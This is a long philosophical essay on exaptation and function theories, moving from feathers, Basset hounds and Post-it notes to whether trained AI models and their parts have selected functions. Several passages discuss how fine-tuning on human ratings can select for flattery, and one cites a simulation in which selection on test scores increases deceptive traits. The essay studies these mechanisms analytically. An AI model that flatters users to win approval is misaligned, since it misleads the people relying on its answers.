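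Feathers probably had a use before flight. On the account that Gould and Vrba borrow, feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm, then helped them catch insects, and only later served for flight. A feature rarely suits its new role perfectly, so selection then modifies it, and Gould and Vrba call the results secondary adaptations. The African black heron, for example, spreads its wings over shallow water to make shade in which it can see fish. Its wings are the same as those of related species that don't fish this way, so they are an exaptation for fishing, while the inherited habit of spreading them over the water is an adaptation.

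### When a new use becomes a new function

Gould and Vrba reserved the word "function" for adaptations and held that exaptations have only "effects". A feature's function then depends on its origin, so the basic design of the feather would have no function in flight, although birds have depended on it to fly for perhaps 150 million years. On a theory that also counts what a feature was kept for, flight became a function of feathers once it began to explain why birds still had them.

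Exaptation is harder to identify in artifacts, because people use things in new ways all the time. Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, use cake pans as an example. They do not count it as exaptation if a designer only imagines a cake pan as a flying toy, or redesigns one as a frisbee but never sells it, because no market has changed. It is exaptation if a shop sells ordinary cake pans as flying discs and people buy them, even though the pans are unchanged, or if a redesigned disc sells. They are unsure whether it counts when children throw their parents' cake pans at each other.

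Under a simple intention theory, a pan gains a new function as soon as a child picks it up to throw. Throwing is a selected function only if it helps explain why people continue to make or keep such pans. The number of children who throw them doesn't matter if the factory would have made the same pans anyway. Redesign isn't necessary, but it is good evidence, since a manufacturer who changes a product to suit a new use is evidently making it for that use.

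### The Basset hound's ears

Eaton uses the Basset hound to argue that a function can change while the feature stays the same. Breeders developed the dog to track small game, and according to Eaton its long ears helped to trap scent near the nose. Few Americans hunt with Bassets now. The ears keep air out and make infections more likely, yet breeders still choose long-eared dogs for mating because buyers find them endearing. Eaton concludes that the ears have acquired the proper function of looking cute and that they are also an exaptation. This contradicts Gould and Vrba's rule that exaptations have only effects, not functions, but it follows from a theory on which continuing selection is enough to give a feature a proper function. On Godfrey-Smith's definition, only recent selection counts, so trapping scent is no longer a function of the ears.

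An intention theorist can reach the same verdict by counting the intentions of today's breeders, who want appealing dogs. The theories have different implications if the breeders' reasons differ from the buyers'. Suppose breeders keep the ears long only because dog show judges expect it, but would have given up the breed if families had not found the ears charming. The breeders then intend to satisfy the judges, but the ears' charm is part of why long-eared Bassets still exist.

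A system theory gives the Basset's ears a function relative to whatever capacity we want to explain. They contribute to tracking when the dog follows a rabbit and to its appeal when it lies on a sofa. One dog's ears can have both functions, and could have had both a century ago. Under this theory, then, the ears' functions haven't changed, only which capacity people care about. The theory also doesn't explain why breeders tolerate the ear infections.

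### Records, sockets, glue and modelling clay

The phonograph changed its function against its inventor's wishes. *The Economic Implications of Exaptation* (Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman, 2002) reports that Edison published a list of ten possible uses in 1878, apparently in order of priority. Dictation came first and music fourth, so Eaton exaggerates slightly in calling music almost an afterthought. Edison sold the machine to offices for ten years, and at one point declared that it had no commercial value. Other entrepreneurs put it in a cabinet with a coin slot and took it to funfairs and seaside resorts. Edison still refused to accept this jukebox as a legitimate use in 1891, and gave way only in the mid-1890s. By then music was driving phonograph sales. The jukebox makers certainly intended to play music, however, so the case is evidence only against theories in which the original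 inventor's intentions determine an artifact's function.

The turntable's function changed again after digital recordings arrived in the 1980s. Eaton observes that the main buyers of turntables are now listeners who prefer analogue sound and disc jockeys, who can speed up a record, reverse it or scratch it by hand. Most people who only wanted to hear a song have switched to other devices. Companies therefore still make turntables in large part because of what the remaining buyers value in them.

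The cigarette-lighter socket in a car is an even clearer case, because its original use has nearly gone. Eaton points out that the socket now serves mainly to power portable accessories, and that the lighter is typically an optional extra. A carmaker that fits the socket without the lighter can hardly be doing so for smokers. Powering accessories explains why cars still have the socket, but not why it is so wide. Its width comes from the lighter, and has presumably stayed the same because millions of chargers now fit it.

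The adhesive on Post-it notes originally had no function. In 1968, Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong glue at the American company 3M when he produced one that held paper weakly and peeled off cleanly. Some years later, his colleague Art Fry tried it on bookmarks because he wanted them to stay in a hymn book without damaging it. This gave the adhesive a use, but its weakness acquired a selected function only when 3M began making notes with it and continued because people liked being able to move them. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the adhesive resembles the unfused skull more than the feather, since it was a useless by-product before it was an exaptation.

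Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that it became a toy because its manufacturer began selling it as one and improving it for play, with colours and moulds. The paper contrasts it with WD-40, a spray whose name stands for "water displacement". Many people use WD-40 to lubricate hinges and loosen rust, but the basic product seems to have stayed largely the same, so the paper holds that it is still "just a water displacer".

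Their verdict on Play-Doh is right, but their test is too strict for WD-40. The spray's formula did not change for its new use, but neither did the Basset's ears. If the manufacturer keeps selling the same formula because so many customers want a lubricant, then lubrication explains why the spray is still sold and is one of its selected functions. The lack of redesign shows only that the formula already suited its new use well enough, or that nobody bothered to improve it. Whether lubrication is a selected function depends on whether the firm would still make WD-40 if it only displaced water.

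### Exaptation in industry

Dew and colleagues brought the idea into economics to explain where new markets come from. They argue that people typically develop a technology for one purpose, move it into another field with little alteration, and then adapt it to its new customers. The compact disc, for instance, began as a way to play music without wear. Researchers at the laboratory that developed it then used it to store their experimental data.

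One example is the low fuel consumption of Japanese cars. Americans bought these cars in the 1960s because they were cheap. The cars were also small and so used little petrol, but few American buyers cared about that. After the oil price quadrupled in 1973, low fuel consumption became a reason to buy them, and Honda advertised its 1976 Accord as 40% more economical than comparable American cars. Buyers had begun selecting for what had been a by-product, and the manufacturers noticed and started designing for it.

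Later work added that a radical exaptation may need a new niche as well as a modified product. Andriani and colleagues credit this point partly to a 2013 paper by Andriani and Cohen. A niche includes the customers, habits and other products that the new use depends on. For example, jukeboxes created demand for a steady supply of new recordings, which Dew and colleagues say laid the basis of the music industry.

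Andriani and colleagues also tried to measure how common exaptation is by studying medicines. They listed the uses for which 83 drugs with new active ingredients, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1998 and 2000, first entered the market. They collected the further uses that had emerged by 2013 from a commercial database. American doctors may prescribe a drug for a purpose the agency has not approved, and do so in about a fifth of prescriptions.

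The researchers first measured how far apart the old and new diseases were in a standard medical classification, as one test of whether a later use was an exaptation. This distance can mislead, because a drug that eases pain in cancer patients may be listed under cancer, so two coders also compared the diseases and how the drug acts in each. Uses that scientists had published before the drug came to market did not count. The coders classed 179 of 430 later uses (42%) as exaptations. Forty-six of the drugs had none, and one had 45. About 20 of the later uses gave patients a treatment that was new to the world or radically better than before, and nearly all of these were exaptations.

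The 42% measures how often a later use is remote from the first one. It doesn't measure how often a new use keeps a drug in production, although Andriani and colleagues say their criterion is market demand. The database lists uses that medical evidence supports, and a drug may have several such uses that add almost nothing to its sales. Thalidomide, the extreme case in their sample, is still made because of its later uses. It went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative, and its makers withdrew it after it caused severe malformations in unborn children. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a leprosy patient to dull the pain of a complication of the disease, and the complication itself cleared up. Doctors later found that it also worked against a cancer, multiple myeloma.

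Critics say that exaptation is too broad a concept to be useful. Dew and colleagues define an exaptation as a feature "co-opted for its present role from some other origin", which seems to include a fork that someone uses to scrub pans. They also say that nobody could list all of a technology's possible uses in advance. In its early search for customers, the company that became Sony printed a pamphlet with 999 uses for the tape recorder. If each of these uses counts as an exaptation, the word means little more than "new use".

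Biologists also object that "adaptation" already covers the cases called exaptations. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) argues that "adaptation" describes penguin wings perfectly well, since selection has reshaped them for swimming. In *Exapting Exaptation*, Larson, Stephens and colleagues argue that all adaptations are also exaptations, because nearly every trait developed from an earlier version with a different use. They would keep the word only for cases in which somebody deliberately gives a thing a new function, as when Trinidadian carnival musicians made drums from oil containers.

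This would make the term more precise, but it would exclude functions that change without anyone intending it. Larson and colleagues themselves describe bits of grammar that lose their purpose, survive for generations as "junk" and eventually help speakers express something else. It matters more whether the new use explains why the feature persists now than whether we call this exaptation or adaptation. That condition excludes the fork and most of Sony's 999 uses, but it doesn't require anyone to have planned the change.

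### Graphics chips

Graphics chips draw images by doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once. Training a neural network also requires a lot of simple arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a record-breaking image classifier on two graphics cards. This was only a new use for those two cards, rather than a new function, because they had been made for video games.

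Retention for the new function followed within a few years. In 2017 Nvidia released a chip with special circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Its leading data-centre chips have no display output. The matrix circuits are secondary adaptations, like the colours in Play-Doh, and the chips that contain them are for running neural networks. Gaming cards are still for graphics, so one lineage has split into two with different functions. Because Nvidia planned these changes, the intended and selected functions of its AI chips are the same.

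### From predictor to assistant

Before developers could reliably turn pretrained language models into assistants, users could get answers from the models by phrasing a question so that an answer would naturally come next. They were using a text predictor as an assistant, much as people use a fork as a scrubber.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changed this, because developers now train the model further to answer questions, give advice and keep an agreeable tone. In their view, the model now resembles Play-Doh more than WD-40. They add that prediction alone leaves too much unexplained. A model that has learned to answer questions about baseball and one that has learned to give advice on baking both work by predicting text, but that doesn't explain why only the second can describe how to whisk an egg.

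Developers fine-tune each new model to answer users and keep the versions that answer well, because people want assistants. Answering is therefore a selected function of these models as well as an intended one. Producing text piece by piece is now a means of answering, as spinning is a fan's means of moving air. Whether pretraining gives functions to the parts inside a model is a separate question.

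### Chatbots as companions

Many people now treat general-purpose chatbots as friends or confidants. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people worldwide. A third said they had an AI companion, although about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* covers a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half of whom had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

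Most of this companionship takes place on products offered for general use. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that 83% of the companion users in the Elon survey had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and only 8% had used Character.AI, an app built for companionship. Companionship is an intended function of such an app, and it is also a selected function if customers keep the app in business because it provides companionship.

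For the general chatbots, these surveys establish only a new use. They count users, which can't show that a company kept or altered a model because people confided in it. Companionship may have had no more influence on ChatGPT than card games had on the paper clip. More than a third of the companion users in the Elon survey said that their chatbot agrees with them too much, but this doesn't show how the tendency got into the model or why it is still there. The evidence would have to come from the companies' decisions. It would count as retention if a firm released one version rather than another because test users grew more attached to it, or brought back a withdrawn model because people missed its company.

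## Whether trained AI models and their inner parts have functions

Developers choose what a neural network should get better at, such as predicting the next word, but they don't write the parts of the network that perform the task. The training procedure is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine learning course often have to program its central algorithm themselves. The trained network, however, is opaque because nobody can survey everything in it that affects its behaviour.

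A whole chatbot clearly has an intended function, because a company built it to answer people. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) traces every goal in building such a system to some person's choice. People chose even next-word prediction as a proxy, hoping it would produce a program that could handle language. But a purpose for the whole network doesn't obviously give a purpose to one unit among millions, or to a pattern of activity that no engineer has noticed.

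### Parts that nobody designed

The philosopher Hurshman argued in the journal *Synthese* in 2024 that the parts of opaque networks have no functions that come from intentions. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, challenged this at ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. On the summary in Williams's paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

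- A part gets a function from engineers' intentions only if the engineers have the right beliefs about how that part works.
- Engineers have no such beliefs about the parts of an opaque network, which emerge during training.
- So these parts have no functions that derive from engineers' intentions.

The ICE theory supports the first premise, since it lets people ascribe a function to a thing only if they believe the thing can perform it. The second premise depends on what engineers know, and they can learn more. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate program, to read information from the network's inner activity. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black,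 white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activity that represented a square, the network's predicted moves changed as if the board had changed.

An engineer who knew this and deliberately kept that part of the network would give it an intended function on Artiga's theory, much as the gardener does with the uncut plants. But nobody has examined most parts of commercial models this closely, so Hurshman's conclusion still applies to most of them.

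Opacity also makes system functions hard to find. *Making sense of transformer success* observes that Cummins wanted each sub-task in an analysis matched to the component that performs it, and that this is hardly possible for language models. But the obstacle here is that we don't know what the parts do. A part may contribute to what the network can do before anyone has found it, whereas engineers can't intend a part to do something they have never thought of.

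### Training as a source of functions

A part that nobody intended might still get a function from the history of its training. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly measures the network's loss L, a number that is higher the worse the network's outputs are. For each weight w, it calculates how much L would change if w were slightly larger, and then moves w a small step in whichever direction lowers L:

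new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training gives functions to the features it stabilises. A feature's function is to do whatever caused training to stabilise it. One of Butlin's examples is AlexNet, an image classifier by Krizhevsky and colleagues that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. A pattern of activity inside it may correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve the weights through which the pattern produces the answer "panda". If a picture of a badger later triggers the pattern, the pattern has failed by a standard that comes from its training history.

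Goldstein and Levinstein similarly hold that the function of a set of weights depends on how it helped to reduce the loss. Williams lists Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* among works that appeal to the history of AI systems. These philosophers mostly use functions to explain what a network's inner states represent. They borrow the idea from theories of animal minds, which hold that a state of a frog's brain represents flies if similar states helped earlier frogs survive by carrying information about flies.

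A feature can persist because of its effects and still have no function. Boorse's example is a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who names particular processes that confer functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than looking for one rule that excludes all such cases. Unlike gas leaks, both of these processes can build complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes.

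Butlin also distinguishes features with functions from whole systems with goals. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the system's answer has no effect on which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its actions help determine the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of:

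R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that moving left scores nothing but leads to a place where the program can score heavily. Once the program has learned the value of that place, its estimate for moving left rises too, so it can come to move left because of what that makes possible later. Butlin holds that a system has a goal only if its training is sensitive to such delayed benefits. On this view, AlexNet has no goals, although its parts have functions.

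### What pretraining and fine-tuning keep

Pretraining a language model closely resembles supervised learning. The training text supplies the correct next word, and the model's guess doesn't change the text that follows. The only feedback is how well the model predicted that word. If a medical text contains a mistake about kidneys, a model that predicts the mistake gets a lower loss than one that predicts the truth. This is a good reason to think pretraining selects for predicting words and not for giving true or helpful answers.

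Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that many language models take in and produce only text and, apart from human feedback, are trained only on text. On the face of it, their inner states could then represent only text, which is a related reason to doubt that pretraining could give a model's parts any function that concerns the world.

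When a model is fine-tuned on human ratings, the raters judge whole replies, so their reactions to a reply's accuracy, clarity or tone can also influence which weights the training keeps. Butlin gives the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning its model GPT-3 to respond to prompts in ways that human users judge to be good. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this stage more bluntly as training models to tell people what they want to hear. If a tendency to praise the user earns higher ratings and training strengthens it for that reason, winning approval is one of the tendency's selected functions.

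Parts of a pretrained model may have functions besides predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that some internal grasp of physics helps a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so pretraining can select for tracking the world as a means of prediction. Similarly, hearts are for pumping blood as well as for helping animals reproduce. The part of the Othello network that tracks the squares presumably persisted because tracking them improved the network's move predictions, so tracking them can be its function.

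It is often hard to establish what a part tracks. Williams warns that a model's inner states may match a structure in the world only because that structure matches one in the text, and the structure in the text explains the model's behaviour more directly. For example, Abdou and colleagues found that when text-only models processed words such as "violet" and "turquoise", their inner activity modestly mirrored the similarities between the colours themselves. Training may have favoured this arrangement because it captured how writers use colour words. If so, the match with the colours would be a correlated trait, like the green of the small balls in Sober's toy. To find out, researchers would need cases where the way people write about colours differs from the way colours look.

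Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so it can reuse parts that pretraining made. For example, a part that recognises angry wording may first have helped the model predict angry replies. If fine-tuning keeps that part because it now helps the model choose a soothing reply, the part is an exaptation with a new selected function.

Whether fine-tuning also gives a chatbot goals, in Butlin's sense, depends on what the ratings cover. Butlin holds that a system lacks goals if it only learns which of several options brings the most reward and its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A model that gets one score per reply is partly in this position, because the score doesn't depend on what the user writes afterwards. But within the reply, each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can learn to open in a way that leads to a better-rated ending. By Butlin's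 criteria, such training could give the model the goal of producing a well-rated reply. A goal of steering the conversation would require feedback that covers several exchanges.

### Whether gradient descent selects anything

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* holds that historical theories of function fit artificial systems imperfectly, because engineers arrange the selection. This objection is weak on its own, since breeders also arrange selection and the Basset hound's ears can still have selected functions. A more serious difficulty is that gradient descent adjusts a single network, whereas breeders choose among many dogs. Philosophers have not settled whether AI models undergo selection "in the proper sense", a question raised at the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, held in Copenhagen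 in November 2026.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider only one difference between training and natural selection: mutations are random, while training moves weights towards lower loss. They think this doesn't matter, and they seem to be right. If a toolmaker deliberately improves a handle and people copy it because it works, that history explains the handle's shape just as well as if the improvement had been an accident. But this doesn't address another difference, which is that training has no rival networks to select among. A developer who made a hundred slightly different copies of a network and kept the best would clearly be selecting. Gradient descent instead calculates, from one network, how the loss would change if each weight were slightly different, without running the alternatives. This looks like Griffiths's hypothetical competition, in which a designer compares versions only in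 imagination.

There is an important difference, because the calculation uses what the parts actually did. Suppose that one unit sends its activity to a second unit through a weight w. For a given training example, the gradient for w is:

∂L/∂w = a × δ

Here a is how active the first unit was, and δ is the rate at which the loss would rise as the second unit's input increased. If the first unit was silent, a is zero and the example does not change w. If the first unit was active and more input to the second would have lowered the loss, w increases. A connection therefore becomes strong because of occasions on which the first unit was actually active, not because of imagined successes.

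Millikan's direct condition still isn't met, because no part is a copy of an earlier part. In Garson's theory, lasting longer can substitute for being copied, but only within a population whose members draw on a common resource. A single network is not a population, but its connections might form one.

In plain gradient descent, a connection that makes no difference to the loss has a gradient of zero and stays where it is. Its survival is then no evidence that it does anything. Many developers, however, add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

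new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The number λ sets how fast weights shrink. Useless connections fade, like the eyes of cave animals, while useful ones keep their strength because the gradient keeps restoring them.

Nanda and colleagues saw something like this in a small network that they trained, with weight decay, to do addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised the answers to the training problems but did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method that places numbers around a circle and adds them there. It then lost the parts that had done the memorising, even though they had answered every training problem correctly. Some parts of the network therefore lasted longer than others because of what they did.

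One could argue that connections also share a limited resource, error, though it is an odd thing to call a resource. When several connections could correct the same error and one does so, less error remains to strengthen the others. If Garson's theory allows this, gradient descent can create selected functions. Otherwise, Shea's list still supports that conclusion, because it includes learning from feedback whether or not such learning is a form of selection.

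The parts of a trained model might also have what Millikan calls derived functions, similar to Conley's proposal about the brain. Butlin points out that every learning process comes from natural selection or from design. Gradient descent has the intended function of producing weights that lower the loss, so the weights could inherit functions from it. On this account, the weights can have functions without rivals or copies. The functions of the parts depend on what people intended the algorithm to do, but nobody needs to have beliefs about the parts, so the account conflicts with Hurshman's first premise.

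### Deployment functions

Williams also rejects that premise, but without appealing to training. On Williams's account, an AI system has a *deployment function* to X if people design, deploy or use it to X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict words. A component has a deployment function to Y if it contributes to the system's deployment function by Y-ing.

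Williams's analogy is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but Williams holds that forming them was the minerals' function, since this is how they contributed to the durability the Romans wanted. On this view, an intention for the whole artifact can give functions to parts that nobody understands.

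Roman concrete doesn't show that deployment explains functions better than history does. If builders kept using the mixture because earlier harbour works had lasted, its minerals also had a selected function. The theories would then differ only on the first batch, which had a purpose but no history of success.

The account is also too broad, because it counts some accidental benefits as functions. People built the engine in Wright's example to run smoothly, and the loose nut happens to help it do so, which appears to be enough to give the nut a deployment function.

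Williams argues that deployment functions, unlike Cummins's functions, set a standard. The system is supposed to do its job, so a component that stops making its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning. But a damaged component makes no contribution, so its characteristic contribution has to be identified some other way. The obvious options are to look at what it did before the damage or at what it does in intact copies of the same model. The first option relies on history, though on the history of use rather than training.

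Williams's main objection to historical theories is that they don't provide what researchers who study the insides of AI models usually need. These researchers usually want to predict failures or make models more useful, so they need to know how a component contributes to the tasks people now give the model. That contribution may differ from the one that training stabilised the component for. The objection is fair for much of their work, but someone who wants to know why a model flatters its users also needs to know how the tendency arose, which a theory of present use can't explain.

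### A mood detector in a tax helper

Imagine a part of a language model that becomes active when a user is irritated and makes the reply gentler. Raters preferred the gentler replies, so fine-tuning kept the part. A firm then uses the model, unchanged, in a tax helper whose only job is to state the rules correctly. What the part is for, and whether it is working, depends on the theory:

| What the part does in the tax helper | Selected function from training | Deployment function |
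|---|---|---|
| Detects irritation, with no effect on accuracy | Detecting irritation; it works | None |
| Responds to calm questions about penalties and so helps the model find the right rule | Detecting irritation; it gives false alarms | Picking out questions about penalties; it works |
| Detects irritation and makes the model accept an annoyed user's false claim | Detecting irritation; it works | None |
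| Stops responding to anything | Detecting irritation; it malfunctions | None, unless it previously helped |

In the case of the false claim, the tax helper as a whole malfunctions on Williams's account because it gives wrong advice, but the part isn't failing at any task the account assigns to it. The historical view implies that the part is doing what training kept it for. This helps explain why the errors occur with annoyed users and suggests that they may recur in other products built on the same model. An engineer at the tax firm would want Williams's account to recognise the fault and the historical view to trace it.

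The historical verdicts depend on what the raters could see. If they judged only written conversations, training may have kept the part because it detected angry wording rather than anger. A furious taxpayer who writes politely would then not count as a case the part missed.

A part's intended and selected functions can also come to match. If the firm fine-tunes the model on tax questions, and the part survives because it picks out questions about penalties, then picking out those questions becomes a selected function as well. Merely deploying the model doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't change the weights.

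Deployment functions can surprise everyone, as the minerals would have surprised the Romans, but they always serve some purpose that a designer, deployer or user has for the whole system. Selected functions need not serve any such purpose. If raters unknowingly gave higher scores to replies that flattered them, training could keep a part whose function is to flatter people, even though nobody wanted a flattering model.

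## How AI traits are varied, copied and kept

Whether training selects among the parts of a single network is debatable, but people clearly select among whole models. They release one version and drop another, build new models out of old ones, and copy instructions that worked for somebody else. Each of these choices can spread or eliminate a trait such as flattery, even if the people choosing never think about it.

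*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, discusses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must vary, some variants must survive or reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. Both dog breeding and life in the wild meet these conditions, because they don't specify who or what does the selecting. For an AI trait, the corresponding questions are what varies between versions, what people copy, and what determines which versions they copy.

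### Where versions compete

AI systems meet these conditions in at least five places:

| Where versions compete | What varies | What people copy | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate versions inside a company | Training data, reward models and the resulting weights | The weights of the released version and the methods behind it | Test scores, A/B tests and the judgement of staff |
| Products in a market | Behaviour, price and design | Designs that sell, including those of rivals | Customers' money and attention |
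| Open models, whose weights anyone can download | Weights and documentation after further training | The parent model's weights | Which models other developers choose to build on |
| System prompts, the written instructions a model receives before the user's first message | Wording | Text | Results and costs that the people running the product notice |
| Model outputs that become training data | Replies | Patterns in the text, which another model learns | Filters, ratings and what people choose to publish |

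The versions that compete inside a company are usually closely related. Developers might train several candidates from one pretrained model, using different mixtures of ratings, and release only one. They often build the next version from the released model's weights or by the same methods, so its traits tend to carry over. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, argues that scores on standard tests dominate release decisions.

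Customers choose whole products, so a trait can spread in a market merely because the product that has it is cheap. Firms also borrow from one another. Boudry and Friederich point out that this tangles technological lineages, and they think it weakens natural selection. But a feature can have a clear history even if the products containing it do not. Gated units, for example, spread between rival firms, and developers began copying them because they lowered error.

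Changing a system prompt can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Two products built on one model can therefore differ in how much they flatter users, and a firm can copy a successful prompt in seconds.

Developers can also copy a model's traits by training a new model on its replies, a practice called distillation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count it among the ways in which model lineages replicate. The new model can pick up the old model's habits even if it has a different size and structure and contains none of the old model's parts. A behaviour can therefore be older than any of the parts that produce it.

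### Inheritance among open models

Open models leave the best public record of descent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Developers who publish a modified model there can name the model they started from, and the paper uses these labels to draw family trees.

One tree begins with a language model from IBM's Granite series and contains 146 descendants over five generations. The original model has 18 children. Five are fine-tuned versions, and the rest are compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have descendants, so the other 128 models in the tree come from those two.

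Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its task, languages and licence. Related models were more alike than models picked at random. But among fine-tuned models, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite. If two siblings each differed from their parent in a different five entries out of 100, they would differ from each other in ten. The developers must therefore have been changing their models in similar ways.

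These shared changes include changes to the licence, which differed between parent and child in about 15% of 320,065 cases. When it differed, the child's licence was usually more permissive, and sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. The task differed in 23% of cases. Descendants also listed fewer languages and moved towards English only. A parent's documentation was on average twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

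Laufer and colleagues suggest that such trends reflect pressures from the market or developers' habits. The trends alone are not evidence of selection. If every developer shortened the documentation, it would get shorter with each generation even if every model had the same number of descendants. The researchers themselves suspect that the automatic text comes from fine-tuning software. To show selection, they would need to find that models with short documentation have more descendants than similar models with long documentation.

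The study establishes which models descend from which, but it doesn't measure their behaviour. A model's licence or list of languages doesn't show whether it flatters users. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it probably inherits many of its parent's behaviours, but testing this would require giving both models the same questions.

Heavy use also differs from frequent copying. The most downloaded model in the data detects explicit images, while FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most models derived from it.

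### Aim, criterion and trait

People who select among versions have an aim, which is what they want from the product, and need a criterion, which is the test they apply. The trait that makes a version pass may not be one that anybody had in mind. For example, a company might aim for helpful answers and use the share of replies that get a thumbs-up as its criterion. A version could earn those ratings through accuracy or through flattery.

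A trait's selected function depends on how the trait meets the selection criterion, such as high ratings. The company's aim explains why it collects ratings, but doesn't determine which replies get good ones. If the company wants accurate replies and those earn the highest ratings, the criterion serves the company's aim, and the selected function matches the intended one.

People choosing between versions of a model may not know what criterion they are using. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a definite goal, from unconscious selection, in which people merely favour some animals or plants over others. Developers who prefer the version they enjoy talking to would be selecting unconsciously, and a charming manner might determine their choice without being mentioned in any report.

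People can also apply a selection criterion only to what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and describe how breeders who knew nothing of genes sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes because a dormant gene had become active again. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The same limit applies to milder faults, since nobody can deliberately select against a tendency that the tests don't reveal.

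Competition can also work well. Boudry and Friederich argue that flying became safer partly because passengers wanted safety and a disaster could ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. But crashes are widely reported, whereas a user who gets flattering bad advice from an AI model may be satisfied and rate it highly.

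Eicher's simulation measures the effect of a gap between the aim of selection and its criterion. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, each with a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with better scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. When test scores were unrelated to true value, about 25% of the initial beliefs were deceptive by chance, and selection raised this to about 35%. When scores matched true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it shows that selection can increase a harmful trait without favouring harm.

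### Selection in numbers

The geneticist George Price found an equation that divides the change in a trait's average into two parts. One part arises because some versions leave more copies than others. The other, the transmission term, arises because copies differ from their originals. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives both parts. If every copy is exact, the transmission term is zero, and the equation becomes:

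new mean of z − old mean of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in each version, w is the number of copies that version leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if versions with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. It equals the average of (w − w̄)(z − z̄) across versions, where z̄ is the average of z.

Suppose a company has four versions of a chatbot, scored for flattery and accuracy:

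| Version | Flattery | Accuracy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The four versions leave four copies, so the mean number of copies per version, w̄, is 1. Mean flattery starts at 2.5. Version A is 1.5 below the mean and leaves one copy fewer than average, while D is 1.5 above it and leaves one more. B and C leave the average number, so they add nothing to the covariance, which is (1.5 + 0 + 0 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.75. Mean flattery therefore rises from 2.5 to 3.25. For accuracy, the covariance is (−1 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = −0.5, so the mean falls from 3 to 2.5.

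The equation doesn't show that people copied these versions for their flattery. Accuracy predicts the copying better than flattery does, because the number of copies is always 4 minus the accuracy score, whereas B and C differ in flattery but are copied equally often. Yet it would be odd for anyone to want wrong answers. Perhaps the more accurate versions are slower, and users dislike waiting. In that case, selection was for speed, and the extra flattery and lost accuracy are traits correlated with it.

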